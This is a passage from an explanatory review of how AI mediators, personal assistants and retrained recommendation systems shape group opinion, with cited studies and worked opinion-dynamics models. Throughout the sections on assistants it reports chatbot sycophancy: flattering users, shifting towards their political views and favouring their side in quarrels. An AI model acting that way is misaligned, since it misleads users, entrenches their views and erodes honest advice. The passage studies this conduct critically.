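A mediator could produce agreement by siding with the majority, so the researchers estimated how much weight the statements gave each side's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 after members criticised the statements. Even so, members moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

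The writing aids described earlier have a fixed leaning, whereas a fair mediator bases its neutral point on the group's views. In the example with camps at 0.2 and 0.8, a neutral point at the group's average of 0.44 would move the camps to 0.28 and 0.69. This would homogenise opinion without changing the average.

Tessler and colleagues also found some collective shift in opinion when they held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, but opinions on Brexit did not move.

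Either good arguments or a bias in the machine could have had the same effect in every group. The researchers found that groups whose statements leaned further towards a position were not significantly more likely to move towards it. This is some evidence against a bias, but the test compares statements with each other, so it could miss a bias that all of them shared.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective and did not understand the choices behind its design, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. In the co-writing experiments, most participants thought a deliberately biased assistant was balanced, which makes this worry more serious. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a different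 criticism, that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. Tessler and colleagues accept that the group members, who never talked to each other directly, missed the chance to get to know one another. The machine also can't check facts, so a group with mistaken beliefs may agree on a mistaken statement.

Evidence from later trials is thin. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to extend the method to very large groups, but the original experiments used at most five opinions at a time. The paper also describes ways a larger version could be unfair. For example, the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, which would give them less say in the result. The paper points out that the rule for combining the rankings could also be adjusted to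 give minorities more weight, so whoever runs such a mediator has to decide, before the discussion begins, how much a minority should count.

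## Assistants that learn their user's views and agree with them

A personal assistant deals with one person, whereas the Habermas Machine starts from the opinions of a whole group. The assistant may also remember what its user said last week or last year. Assistants show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with their users or flatter them, and critics fear that a billion people will each have an assistant that confirms what they already think. The effect on a population depends on whether the assistant agrees with the user's present opinion, a stronger version of it, or an earlier opinion.

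### Echo, memory and exaggeration

In the two-camp example, A, B and C again start at 0.2, D and E start at 0.8, and ε = 0.22. Each person now has their own assistant, with w = 0.1. If each assistant states its user's current opinion, the camps stay at 0.2 and 0.8, as they did when each camp had its own oracle.

An assistant that echoes its user doesn't stop people from agreeing if they can hear each other. With ε = 0.35, the five people started from their original opinions and reached consensus at 0.433. When each of them gave a tenth of their weight to an echoing assistant, they still reached consensus, at 0.434. The drawback of an echoing assistant is that it takes the place of something more useful, such as a shared oracle, which united the two camps in eleven steps when given the same weight.

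An assistant that keeps repeating the user's original opinion has the same effect as stubbornness, with w in place of s. In the group with ε = 0.35, the five people then end between 0.40 and 0.49, each a tenth as far from the average as at the start. Some of their original disagreement remains even though none of them is stubborn.

Exaggeration pushes people away from the middle of the scale. Suppose the assistant overstates each person's distance from 0.5 by half, so people at 0.2 hear 0.05 and people at 0.8 hear 0.95. After one step the camps are at 0.185 and 0.815, and the gap between them has grown from 0.60 to 0.63. The assistant then exaggerates these new opinions, and the camps eventually reach the two ends of the scale. But exaggeration doesn't always divide people. If all five had started at 0.433, their assistants would lead them all to 0, and they would still agree.

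An assistant that only repeats a user's view can have the same effect as one that exaggerates it, if the user mistakes the repetition for independent evidence. Suppose someone is 60% sure of a hunch and believes their assistant judges such things correctly 70% of the time. If the assistant agrees, the usual rules of probability imply that they should become 78% sure. If they ask twice more and treat each agreement as new evidence, they reach 95%. But an assistant that always agrees gives them no evidence. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even an ideally rational user can spiral this way as the assistant validates bolder and bolder versions of an idea.

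*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar mechanism with a classic puzzle in which people try to work out the hidden rule behind some numbers. An ordinary GPT chatbot, with no instruction to be agreeable, behaved much like one instructed to supply examples that fit the user's guess. Users of the ordinary chatbot became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. Random examples of the true rule would have shown them numbers that didn't fit their guess.

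### An assistant with a memory

Real assistants update what they remember. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model this process and its effect on a whole population. They are interested in values, which they describe with 60 numbers per person, but the same equations work for a single opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + w (zᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + c (average of i's contacts − xᵢ(t)) + g (Eᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + noise

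zᵢ(t+1) = zᵢ(t) + r (xᵢ(t) − zᵢ(t))

Here zᵢ is the assistant's running estimate of its user's opinion, and r is the rate at which it learns. The assistant pulls the user towards this estimate with weight w, which Tomašev and colleagues call alignment strength. The user's contacts pull with weight c. Eᵢ, the environment, is the opinion that would serve person i best in present circumstances, and g is how strongly experience corrects people towards it. New technology or an ageing population, for example, might change which values work well.

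Suppose the environment moves by v at every step, and leave out noise and conversation. In the long run, the user and the assistant's estimate also move by v at every step, each a fixed distance behind. The estimate moves by r (x − z), so it must trail the user by v/r. The user moves by g (E − x) − w (x − z), which must also equal v. Substituting v/r for x − z gives

E − x = v (w + r) / (r g)

With r = 0.1 and g = 0.05, a person without an assistant lags 20 steps behind the environment. With w = 0.1, the lag doubles to 40 steps. The next table also shows how long people take to close half the gap after a single sudden change.

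| AI weight (w) | Learning rate (r) | Lag behind steady change, in steps' worth of change | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |

An assistant that learns quickly does little harm because its estimate of the user's views is never far out of date. One that learns slowly and has a lot of influence greatly delays changes in those views. If the assistant also supplies half of what the user learns about the world, and filters it through the same outdated estimate, the lag in the third row rises from 40 to 90.

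If everyone has the same lag, the average opinion falls behind but the spread doesn't change. The lag can create disagreement if only some people use assistants. Suppose five people start with the same opinion, don't talk to one another, and face an environment that moves by 0.002 per step, the default speed in the simulations. If only two of them have an assistant, with w = 0.1 and r = 0.1, those two end up 0.04 behind the other three and stay there as long as the environment keeps moving. Tomašev and colleagues gave everyone the same settings, so their simulations leave this effect out.

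In one simulation, the environment changed abruptly after 30 steps and the model ran for another 120. People with w = 0.1 recovered quickly, while people with w = 0.5 remained far from the new environment, which the researchers describe as trapped. But they prove that people in the basic model always eventually recover from a single change. With the default settings, and without conversation or noise, someone with w = 0.5 would still have about 37% of the gap left when the run ended. This kind of lock-in is therefore temporary, though it could still outlast a career or a government.

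The model also assumes that an assistant contributes only the user's own past, so any influence it has makes people worse adapted. A real assistant also tells people things they don't know. If it doubled g from 0.05 to 0.1 while pulling with w = 0.1, the lag would return to 20.

### Why users might not notice

Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant less when its estimate of them is wrong. The probability of use is

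P = exp(−5 (1 − q) d²)

where d is the distance between the user's opinion and the assistant's estimate, 5 is the default sensitivity to that distance, and q, from 0 up to but not including 1, is how far sycophancy hides it. Under steady change of 0.002 per step with r = 0.1, d is only 0.02. People therefore use the assistant more than 99% of the time, even when they are 0.08 behind the environment. They judge the assistant by how well it matches them, and it matches them well because both are out of date. The paper calls this the trust trap.

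The distance d between a user's view and the assistant's estimate of it is v/r regardless of w, so users can't tell from d that their assistant is holding them back strongly. Sycophancy makes d an even weaker warning. If someone changes their mind so quickly that the estimate is off by 0.5, they use the assistant 29% of the time when q = 0, but 78% of the time when q = 0.8.

In the equations, however, P affects only how many tasks people delegate to an assistant with outdated instructions. The assistant's pull on their opinions stays at w even if they hardly use it. So the model shows how sycophancy could keep people using an outdated assistant, but not how it would change what they think. If the assistant's influence fell as people used it less, they could escape the trap, and sycophancy would then affect their opinions too.

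### Slower institutions and adaptive assistants

People's opinions also shape the circumstances they live in, through laws, schools and workplaces. An extended version of the model lets the environment drift at an outside speed, v₀, while institutions pull it towards the average opinion with strength h. Its actual speed is then

v = v₀ / (1 + (h/g)(1 + w/r))

With h = g = 0.05, society changes at half the outside speed if nobody has an assistant, and at a third of it if everyone has one with w = r = 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because assistants slow people down and people slow down their institutions. The lag between people and institutions grows less than before, from 10 to about 13 times the outside speed, because the institutions slow down too. A survey that compared public opinion with current law could therefore miss much of the effect.

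A remedy called adaptive alignment reduces w when the user is far from the environment and restores it once the user has caught up. In a simulation of a sudden change, this let users move away from their old values, whereas a constant w = 0.8 had kept them close. But when r stayed low, the assistant's estimate of users' values was still near the old ones, and it pulled users part of the way back once w recovered. Raising r at the same time largely solved this.

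To do this, an assistant would need information about the environment's position and would have to treat that position as the right one for its user to move toward. Tomašev and colleagues accept that real systems would have to rely on indirect signals, and that their model can't distinguish progress from harmful change. If a society began to abandon human rights, an adaptive assistant would weaken its users' attachment to those rights just when that attachment was most useful. Raising r all the time avoids this problem because it requires information only about the user, though the researchers warn that very rapid updates could make the system oscillate.

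### Where uniformity comes from

If the environment stops changing, people's opinions settle and each assistant's estimate comes to match its user's opinion. The distance z − x and the assistant's pull both become zero, however large w is, so final opinions depend only on the environment and on other people.

Take one person from each camp, at 0.2 and 0.8, and suppose that each holds the opinion that suits their own circumstances. If they influence each other with weight c, the gap between them settles at

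0.6 × g / (g + 2c)

With c = g = 0.05, it shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. As c grows, both approach 0.5, which suits neither of them. Tomašev and colleagues call this normative mode collapse and present it as one of the two main risks in their study. But w doesn't appear in the formula. The collapse comes from the same repeated averaging as in DeGroot's model and would happen without any assistants.

Assistants do make people more alike if developers give all of them some common values, as Anthropic does with its written constitution for Claude. Suppose a developer pulls every assistant's estimate towards a fixed value C with weight k. Even in a constant environment, each assistant then pulls its user towards C with a strength of

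w k / (r + k)

If w, r and k are all 0.1, this strength is 0.05, the same as g. With C at 0.5 and no conversation, the two people end at 0.35 and 0.65. Their assistants have halved the gap, even though each serves only one user. Adding conversation at c = 0.05 reduces the gap to 0.15.

Common values can also shift the average. If the common values are at 0.8 and nobody talks to anyone else, A, B and C move from 0.2 to 0.5 while D and E stay at 0.8, so the average rises from 0.44 to 0.62. A personal assistant with common values is therefore partly a shared oracle, and how much it unites people depends on how far it favours those values over its user's.

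### How far assistants follow their users

Simulated conversations suggest that current assistants often shift towards their users' political views. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok by having language models pose as users who revealed their different political leanings only indirectly. The conversations covered immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. In 60% to 90% of them, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots also varied their news recommendations, and how confidently they stated the same facts, according to the user's leaning. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views and appeared early in the conversation.

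These results weaken the comparison with an oracle that gives everyone the same answer. Two people who get the same answer at first may get different ones after a few exchanges.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how much real people and a chatbot each changed position during a conversation. They recruited 266 Americans and instructed GPT-4o, now an old model, to argue against each participant's opinion on one of 50 controversial topics for at least ten minutes. A personalised version also received the participant's demographic details, self-description, general opinions and written argument. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web.

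| Group | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

(Both columns are in points on a five-point scale and count movement in either direction.)

The differences between the groups of people could easily be due to chance, so the chatbots had no detectable effect beyond that of reading a statement. The chatbots shifted their positions a good deal, even though they were instructed to disagree. The distance between person and chatbot fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7, with the chatbot accounting for most of the narrowing in 89 of the 166 conversations and the person in only 36. Jiang, Guo and colleagues conclude that personalisation made both people and chatbots move more. However, chance could plausibly explain the difference between the two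 chatbots, and the difference between the people who used them is even smaller.

Researchers also use the word sycophancy for different behaviours. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some studies measure whether a model agrees with false claims, while others measure whether it approves of what users did in a quarrel, supports their political views, or fails to question how they framed a problem. A model could score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

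*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), is the broadest measurement of 2026 models. They sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading consumer products in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each message described one of 30 decisions and which way the user was leaning. Another language model then counted the considerations in each reply for and against that leaning.

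Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. There has been no significant trend since 2024, despite competition, which could have made assistants more agreeable, and two years of public complaints, which could have reduced sycophancy. The test covers only the first reply, so it can't detect an assistant that gives in to the user later, as in the political conversations.

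Assistants also often approve of users' behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models still sided with them 51% of the time. The models tested included GPT-4o and others from its period, so the percentages may not hold for the newest ones.

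### What agreement does to political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on how sycophantic chatbots affect political attitudes. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans in the first experiment had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which validated their view on gun control, challenged it, discussed it without special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs instead. In the second experiment, 1,019 participants discussed abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5.

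Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. The ordinary chatbot had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the same work. These results are evidence that an assistant could make people's attitudes more extreme if a developer or user told it to agree, but they don't show that today's default assistants do so.

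The third experiment, with 1,183 people and chatbots based on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only praised or disputed the user's view. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme people's views became, and validation for most of the effect on enjoyment. Flattery might therefore bring people back without changing their opinions much, while one-sided facts could change them more, even when presented in a polite, neutral tone.

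*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar result for ranked-choice voting, a policy that many people know little about. Participants used an AI search tool that gave them information either for or against the policy, in a neutral or a very sycophantic tone. The choice of information had a strong effect on their attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller one.

People have trouble seeing such a bias when it favours them. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. If they chose their assistants on that basis, they would get one-sided information while believing their source was neutral. This would be a form of selective exposure, the habit of seeking out information that fits one's views, but a single choice of assistant would affect every answer they got from it.

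### Two sides of a quarrel

Assistants that agree with their users can also divide people who have to live or work together. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people exchange eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot did not. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

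The researchers ran two further experiments with 1,605 people, who imagined themselves in a quarrel where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. The effects were larger, and about the same whether the advice sounded warm or mechanical. People trusted the advice less when they believed an AI system had written it, but it influenced them about as much. In an analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after unsupportive advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. The sycophantic advice was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

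These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. So the 1.03-point difference may come partly from disapproving chatbots making people doubt themselves, and it doesn't show how far an agreeable assistant moves someone from where they would otherwise have been.

If two people in a quarrel each consult their own assistant, both may become more confident that they are right. The model would represent this as two people with exaggerating assistants. But each assistant gets only its own user's account, so this could happen even if the assistants judged every account honestly.

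### When sycophantic advice brings people together

The main experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann provides the strongest evidence against the popular fear. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raised incomes but caused inflation. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and instructed to behave like ordinary ChatGPT.

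The chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a conversation, their views were about one standard deviation apart. With one, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of roughly a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

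A second version of the chatbot was instructed to make participants feel confident about their leaning. It gave considerations supporting that leaning 77% of the time, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Sycophancy pushed people apart, but only enough to cancel the convergence the conversation otherwise produced.

The running example shows how agreement and convergence can go together. Suppose an assistant's answer lies between a shared answer O and the user's own opinion:

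answer = O + p (x − O)

With p = 0 the assistant is a shared oracle that gives everyone the same answer, O. With p = 1 it repeats the user's own view, and with p above 1 it exaggerates the user's distance from O. At each step, the user moves towards O by w(1 − p) times that distance. An assistant that mostly agrees with its users can therefore still bring them together, as long as part of what it tells them is the same for everyone. If w = 0.1, p = 0.75 and O is always the group's average, the gap between the two camps shrinks by 2.5% per step, compared with 10% for the shared oracle. The camps come close enough to influence each other after 40 steps instead of ten.

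The data fit this account fairly well. Participants with opposite leanings converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. On questions with a correct answer, conversations with the ordinary chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people who expect flattery discount it. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the rest, which supports this idea, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

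Most of these decisions, such as how to invest three dollars, were not about politics, and few people tie them to their party identity. This probably explains some of the difference from the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which the ordinary chatbot left political attitudes unchanged and the sycophantic one made them more extreme. Neither team found that an ordinary chatbot drives people apart, but both found that extra sycophancy pushes in that direction.

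### Whether people want more agreement

Companies might make assistants more sycophantic if users prefer it. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots and chose them over disagreeable ones.

But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The results probably differ because the teams compared different things. People prefer agreement to disapproval, but the ordinary chatbot already agreed with them, and they didn't want more. Developers may have settled near the level of sycophancy that users like best, in which case competition gives them little reason to make assistants either more or less sycophantic.

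Apart from the ten-minute debates, these conversations lasted at most a few minutes or eight rounds. They can't show what happens when an assistant remembers its user for years, as in the DeepMind model. One longer-term effect may come through users' relationships with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that the change in its title develops over time. If people respond by talking less to friends who disagree with them, the weight c in the model falls, and differences that conversation would have reduced remain, even if the assistant never changes anyone's opinion directly.

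## Systems trained on the opinions they have influenced

A personal assistant can learn from a user whom it also influences, and the same loop can occur across a whole population. A developer trains a system on what people write and click, the system's output changes some of their opinions, and the developer trains the next version on what they write and click afterwards. Rodrigo's oracle was a simple case because it reported an updated average at every step.

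Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) explains that a recommendation can fulfil itself because users click on what ranks highly, while a traffic forecast can defeat itself when drivers crowd onto the recommended route. Economists studied such effects in the 1950s, and Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of performative prediction in 2020, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has influenced produces the same model again. Such a model predicts people as they are after its influence, and they might have been different without it.

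### Why accurate predictions reduce disagreement

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, added retraining to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each person has an innate opinion xᵢ*, which they would hold without any outside influence. In round t, the platform predicts that person i's opinion is fᵢ(t) and shows them content to match. They then enter conversation with the opinion

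(1 − β) xᵢ* + β fᵢ(t)

where β, between 0 and 1, is their susceptibility to the platform. During the conversation they hold on to this opinion with stubbornness s. The platform observes the opinions people express at the end and retrains on them. With perfect prediction, its next prediction for each person is exactly the opinion that person last expressed.

Such a platform can change people's opinions even though it only shows them what they already think. Suppose the five people in the running example give everyone equal weight, with s = 0.5 and β = 0.9, and talk in each round until their opinions settle. E starts the first round at 0.9, and conversation brings E to 0.67. The platform correctly predicts 0.67 and shows E matching content, so E enters the second round at 0.69 and leaves it at 0.57. E ends the third round at 0.52 and eventually settles at 0.48.

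Stubborn people still return to an earlier opinion, but the platform has replaced most of that opinion with the compromise from the previous round. The pull towards other people still comes from conversation. If the five people never talked, perfect predictions would leave their opinions unchanged.

| Susceptibility to the platform (β) | A ends at | E ends at | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
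| 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

(Wu and colleagues leave a person's own opinion out of the average they hear, which would bring these opinions slightly closer together.)

Wu and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same number of contacts, the same stubbornness and the same β, a higher β reduces the variance of opinions and leaves the average unchanged. As β approaches 1, people in any connected network approach consensus, provided they all give some weight to one another. A β near 1 is a strong condition, because it means that people bring almost nothing of their own to each round. With β = 0.1, the platform reduces the standard deviation in the example by only about 5%.

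The result also depends on the platform showing people content that matches their opinions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which users with opinions above 0.5 drift towards 1 and those with opinions below 0.5 drift towards 0. Occasionally recommending different content weakens that loop and keeps opinions at intermediate values.

### Influence between strangers

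A platform can also connect people who have never spoken. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* gives the example of someone who looks at five products on Amazon and then buys a laptop. A stranger who views the same five products the next day will probably see a recommendation for that laptop.

The same can happen with opinions when a platform lacks data on some users and uses data from others instead. Suppose it has data on users A to D but not on E, who talks to nobody. It predicts that E's opinion is the average of the other four, 0.325. If β is 0.5, E moves from 0.9 to 0.61. If A's innate opinion had been 0.4 instead of 0, E would have ended at 0.66, so A influences E without any contact between them.

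Retraining can also amplify a deliberate push. Suppose all five people start at 0 with s = 0.5, and the platform always shows A content at 1, and A gives that content a weight of 0.5. E ignores the platform but talks to everyone. After one round E is at 0.05, and E stays there if B, C and D also ignore the platform. If B, C and D instead have a β of 0.9 and receive accurate predictions, E ends at 0.10, because each retraining preserves part of the shift in their opinions. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that standard experiments may underestimate a platform's influence.

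They tested these results in simulations based on the real network and opinions of 2,163 users of the social network Pokec, whose profiles included free-text answers about smoking. They simulated the influence, drawing β from a distribution centred on 0.9. The platform observed 80% of users, predicted the rest, and retrained 30 times. The variance of opinions fell towards zero whether the platform used perfect prediction, a simple average, linear regression or a neural network. In further runs with the neural network, however, opinions sometimes diverged. The simulations suggest that the mechanism doesn't need perfect predictions or an idealised network. They are not evidence that it has changed anyone's view of smoking, because the researchers assumed the high β.

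### Two camps and a predictor that is slightly off

In all these examples, people can influence one another however far apart their opinions are. Under bounded confidence, a perfect predictor would leave two separate camps where they are, as an echoing assistant would. A slightly inaccurate predictor can unite them, as the following illustration shows. The illustration is simpler than the model of Wu and colleagues and has no innate opinions.

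A, B and C again start at 0.2 and D and E at 0.8, with ε = 0.22 and w = 0.1. The system predicts each person's opinion by weighting their last opinion at 80% and the population average, 0.44, at 20%. Its first predictions are 0.248 for the lower camp and 0.728 for the upper one. Each person moves a tenth of the way towards their prediction, so the gap between the camps shrinks by 2%. The system then retrains on the new opinions, and the gap shrinks by another 2% at each step. After 50 steps the camps are within ε of each other, and conversation brings all five people to 0.44.

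Without retraining, the system would keep repeating its first predictions, and the camps would settle at 0.248 and 0.728, still 0.48 apart. The error would then close only a fifth of the gap. It leads to consensus because the developer keeps retraining the system on opinions the error has already shifted.

A little stubbornness prevents this. If people keep a weight of 0.05 on their original opinions, the gap settles at 0.43. Wu and colleagues got a different result because their system also changes the opinion that stubborn people return to, whereas the system here changes only people's current opinions. Long-term experiments could test which assumption is closer to reality.

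### Losing the rare views

Retraining can also remove views from circulation. When developers train language models on the output of earlier models, rare material tends to disappear first, in a process known as model collapse. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) asks whether something similar could happen to human knowledge.

In Peterson's simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people buys a sample from the whole distribution, buys a cheaper one from an AI system, or buys nothing. The AI system's samples all come from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which leaves out about two fifths of the distribution. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge, and people earn more the closer their sample brings it to the truth.

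Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. When AI samples cost as much as full ones, the distance after nine generations is 0.09. A 20% discount on AI samples raises it to 0.22, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth, and a 50% discount raises it to 0.40.

The loss grows over time only if each new generation takes existing public knowledge to be the full range and searches only within it. Without this assumption, the tails become thinner but the loss doesn't grow. Peterson suggests that a generation could also be a step in a chain of AI systems, such as a summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited Wikipedia pages. The size of the effect also depends on how much the AI leaves out, and a cut-off at two standard deviations does little harm.

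Peterson's model concerns knowledge, but the same cut-off could distort a summary of opinions. Applied to the five people's original opinions, it would leave only B and C, at 0.2 and 0.4. The summary would omit both extremes, and its average would be 0.3 instead of 0.44.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes another route to the same problem. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, so AI advice that replaces this effort can deplete shared knowledge even if the advice is good. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how strongly AI reduces effort, which the first paper did not measure, and on the increasingly doubtful assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

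### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The previous section described assistants that hold a single user to their past values, whereas this hypothesis is mainly about beliefs that a whole population shares.

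In their mathematical model, people measure some unknown quantity, report what they believe to an AI system and receive its summary of everyone's reports. They treat the summary as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier reports. The AI system makes the same mistake about them, so both count the same evidence repeatedly and become more and more certain. If N − 1 people use one AI system, they are sure to miss the truth when

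(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person's report and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI's. Otherwise their own measurements lead them to the truth. With 100 people, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be slightly above 0.1.

This threshold is low, and lower still for a billion users, if the AI's trust in each user stays the same as the group grows. But that trust may shrink. If the AI divides a total trust of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. People would then have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, however many users there were.

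Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents based on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether people will remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

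The oracle model predicts the convergence but not the extreme position. In the Ginsburg debate the average began near 0.5, so an authority that only reported the average would have kept it there. The language model's own leaning could explain the shift, as it did in other simulated societies. The agents had no access to new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether evidence would have changed their minds.

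### Evidence from chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

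The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers then checked whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study, though other measures gave mixed results for one switch. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after switches, but only two declines were statistically significant.

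These results are weak evidence for lock-in. The measure records which concepts people mention, and people can discuss fewer topics while still disagreeing about them just as much. A new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides its training on recent human data, and any of these could change what people use it for. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

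### What could break the loop

Fresh human data is the most obvious remedy. Hardt considers outcomes that depend partly on a model's predictions and partly on something the model doesn't influence, which he calls a stable signal. The time people spend watching a video, for example, depends on both how prominently the platform displays it and how good it is. Hardt proves that retraining can recover the pattern of the stable signal even when the model's influence is much stronger, as long as the developer penalises large predictions. In the example with β = 0.9, innate opinions are the stable signal. The five people's opinions keep their original order and relative distances but end up much closer together, so most of the disagreement disappears.

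Data that a model hasn't influenced are also hard to identify. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films, then writes an article based on it without further AI help. A detector of AI-written text would not flag the article, although its substance came from the model. If ChatGPT later searched the web, it could find the article and repeat its own earlier answer, even without being retrained.

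Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if an AI system updates too quickly, essentially no choice of training weights reliably improves people's beliefs across different networks and patterns of use. If it updates slowly enough, some choices do. But this result concerns the accuracy of the consensus, which people in their model reach at any speed. In the two-camp illustration, retraining every ten steps instead of every step only delays contact between the camps from step 50 to step 72. Slow updates also leave assistants with outdated information.

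Competing systems might preserve more variety, as the title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests, but only if they learn from different people. If two companies both train on everyone's posts and make the same predictions as the system in the illustration, the camps converge as they would with one company. If each company trains only on its own camp, the gap remains, as it did with two rival oracles. The specialised systems that Acemoglu and colleagues studied fall between these two cases, and they improve beliefs on every topic compared with having no AI. ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists the effect of several competing platforms among the open questions.

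People can also break the loop by looking elsewhere. In Peterson's model, rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, and people who notice this quickly seek out more of it, which can make up for a larger AI discount. But easy copying weakens the incentive to find things out. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in a changing world who could learn for themselves, which carried a penalty, copy someone else, or copy an AI system that had learned from everyone. In the long run, about 58% knew the best thing to do, the same as when nobody could copy, because copying spread until too few people were producing new knowledge for copying to be an advantage.

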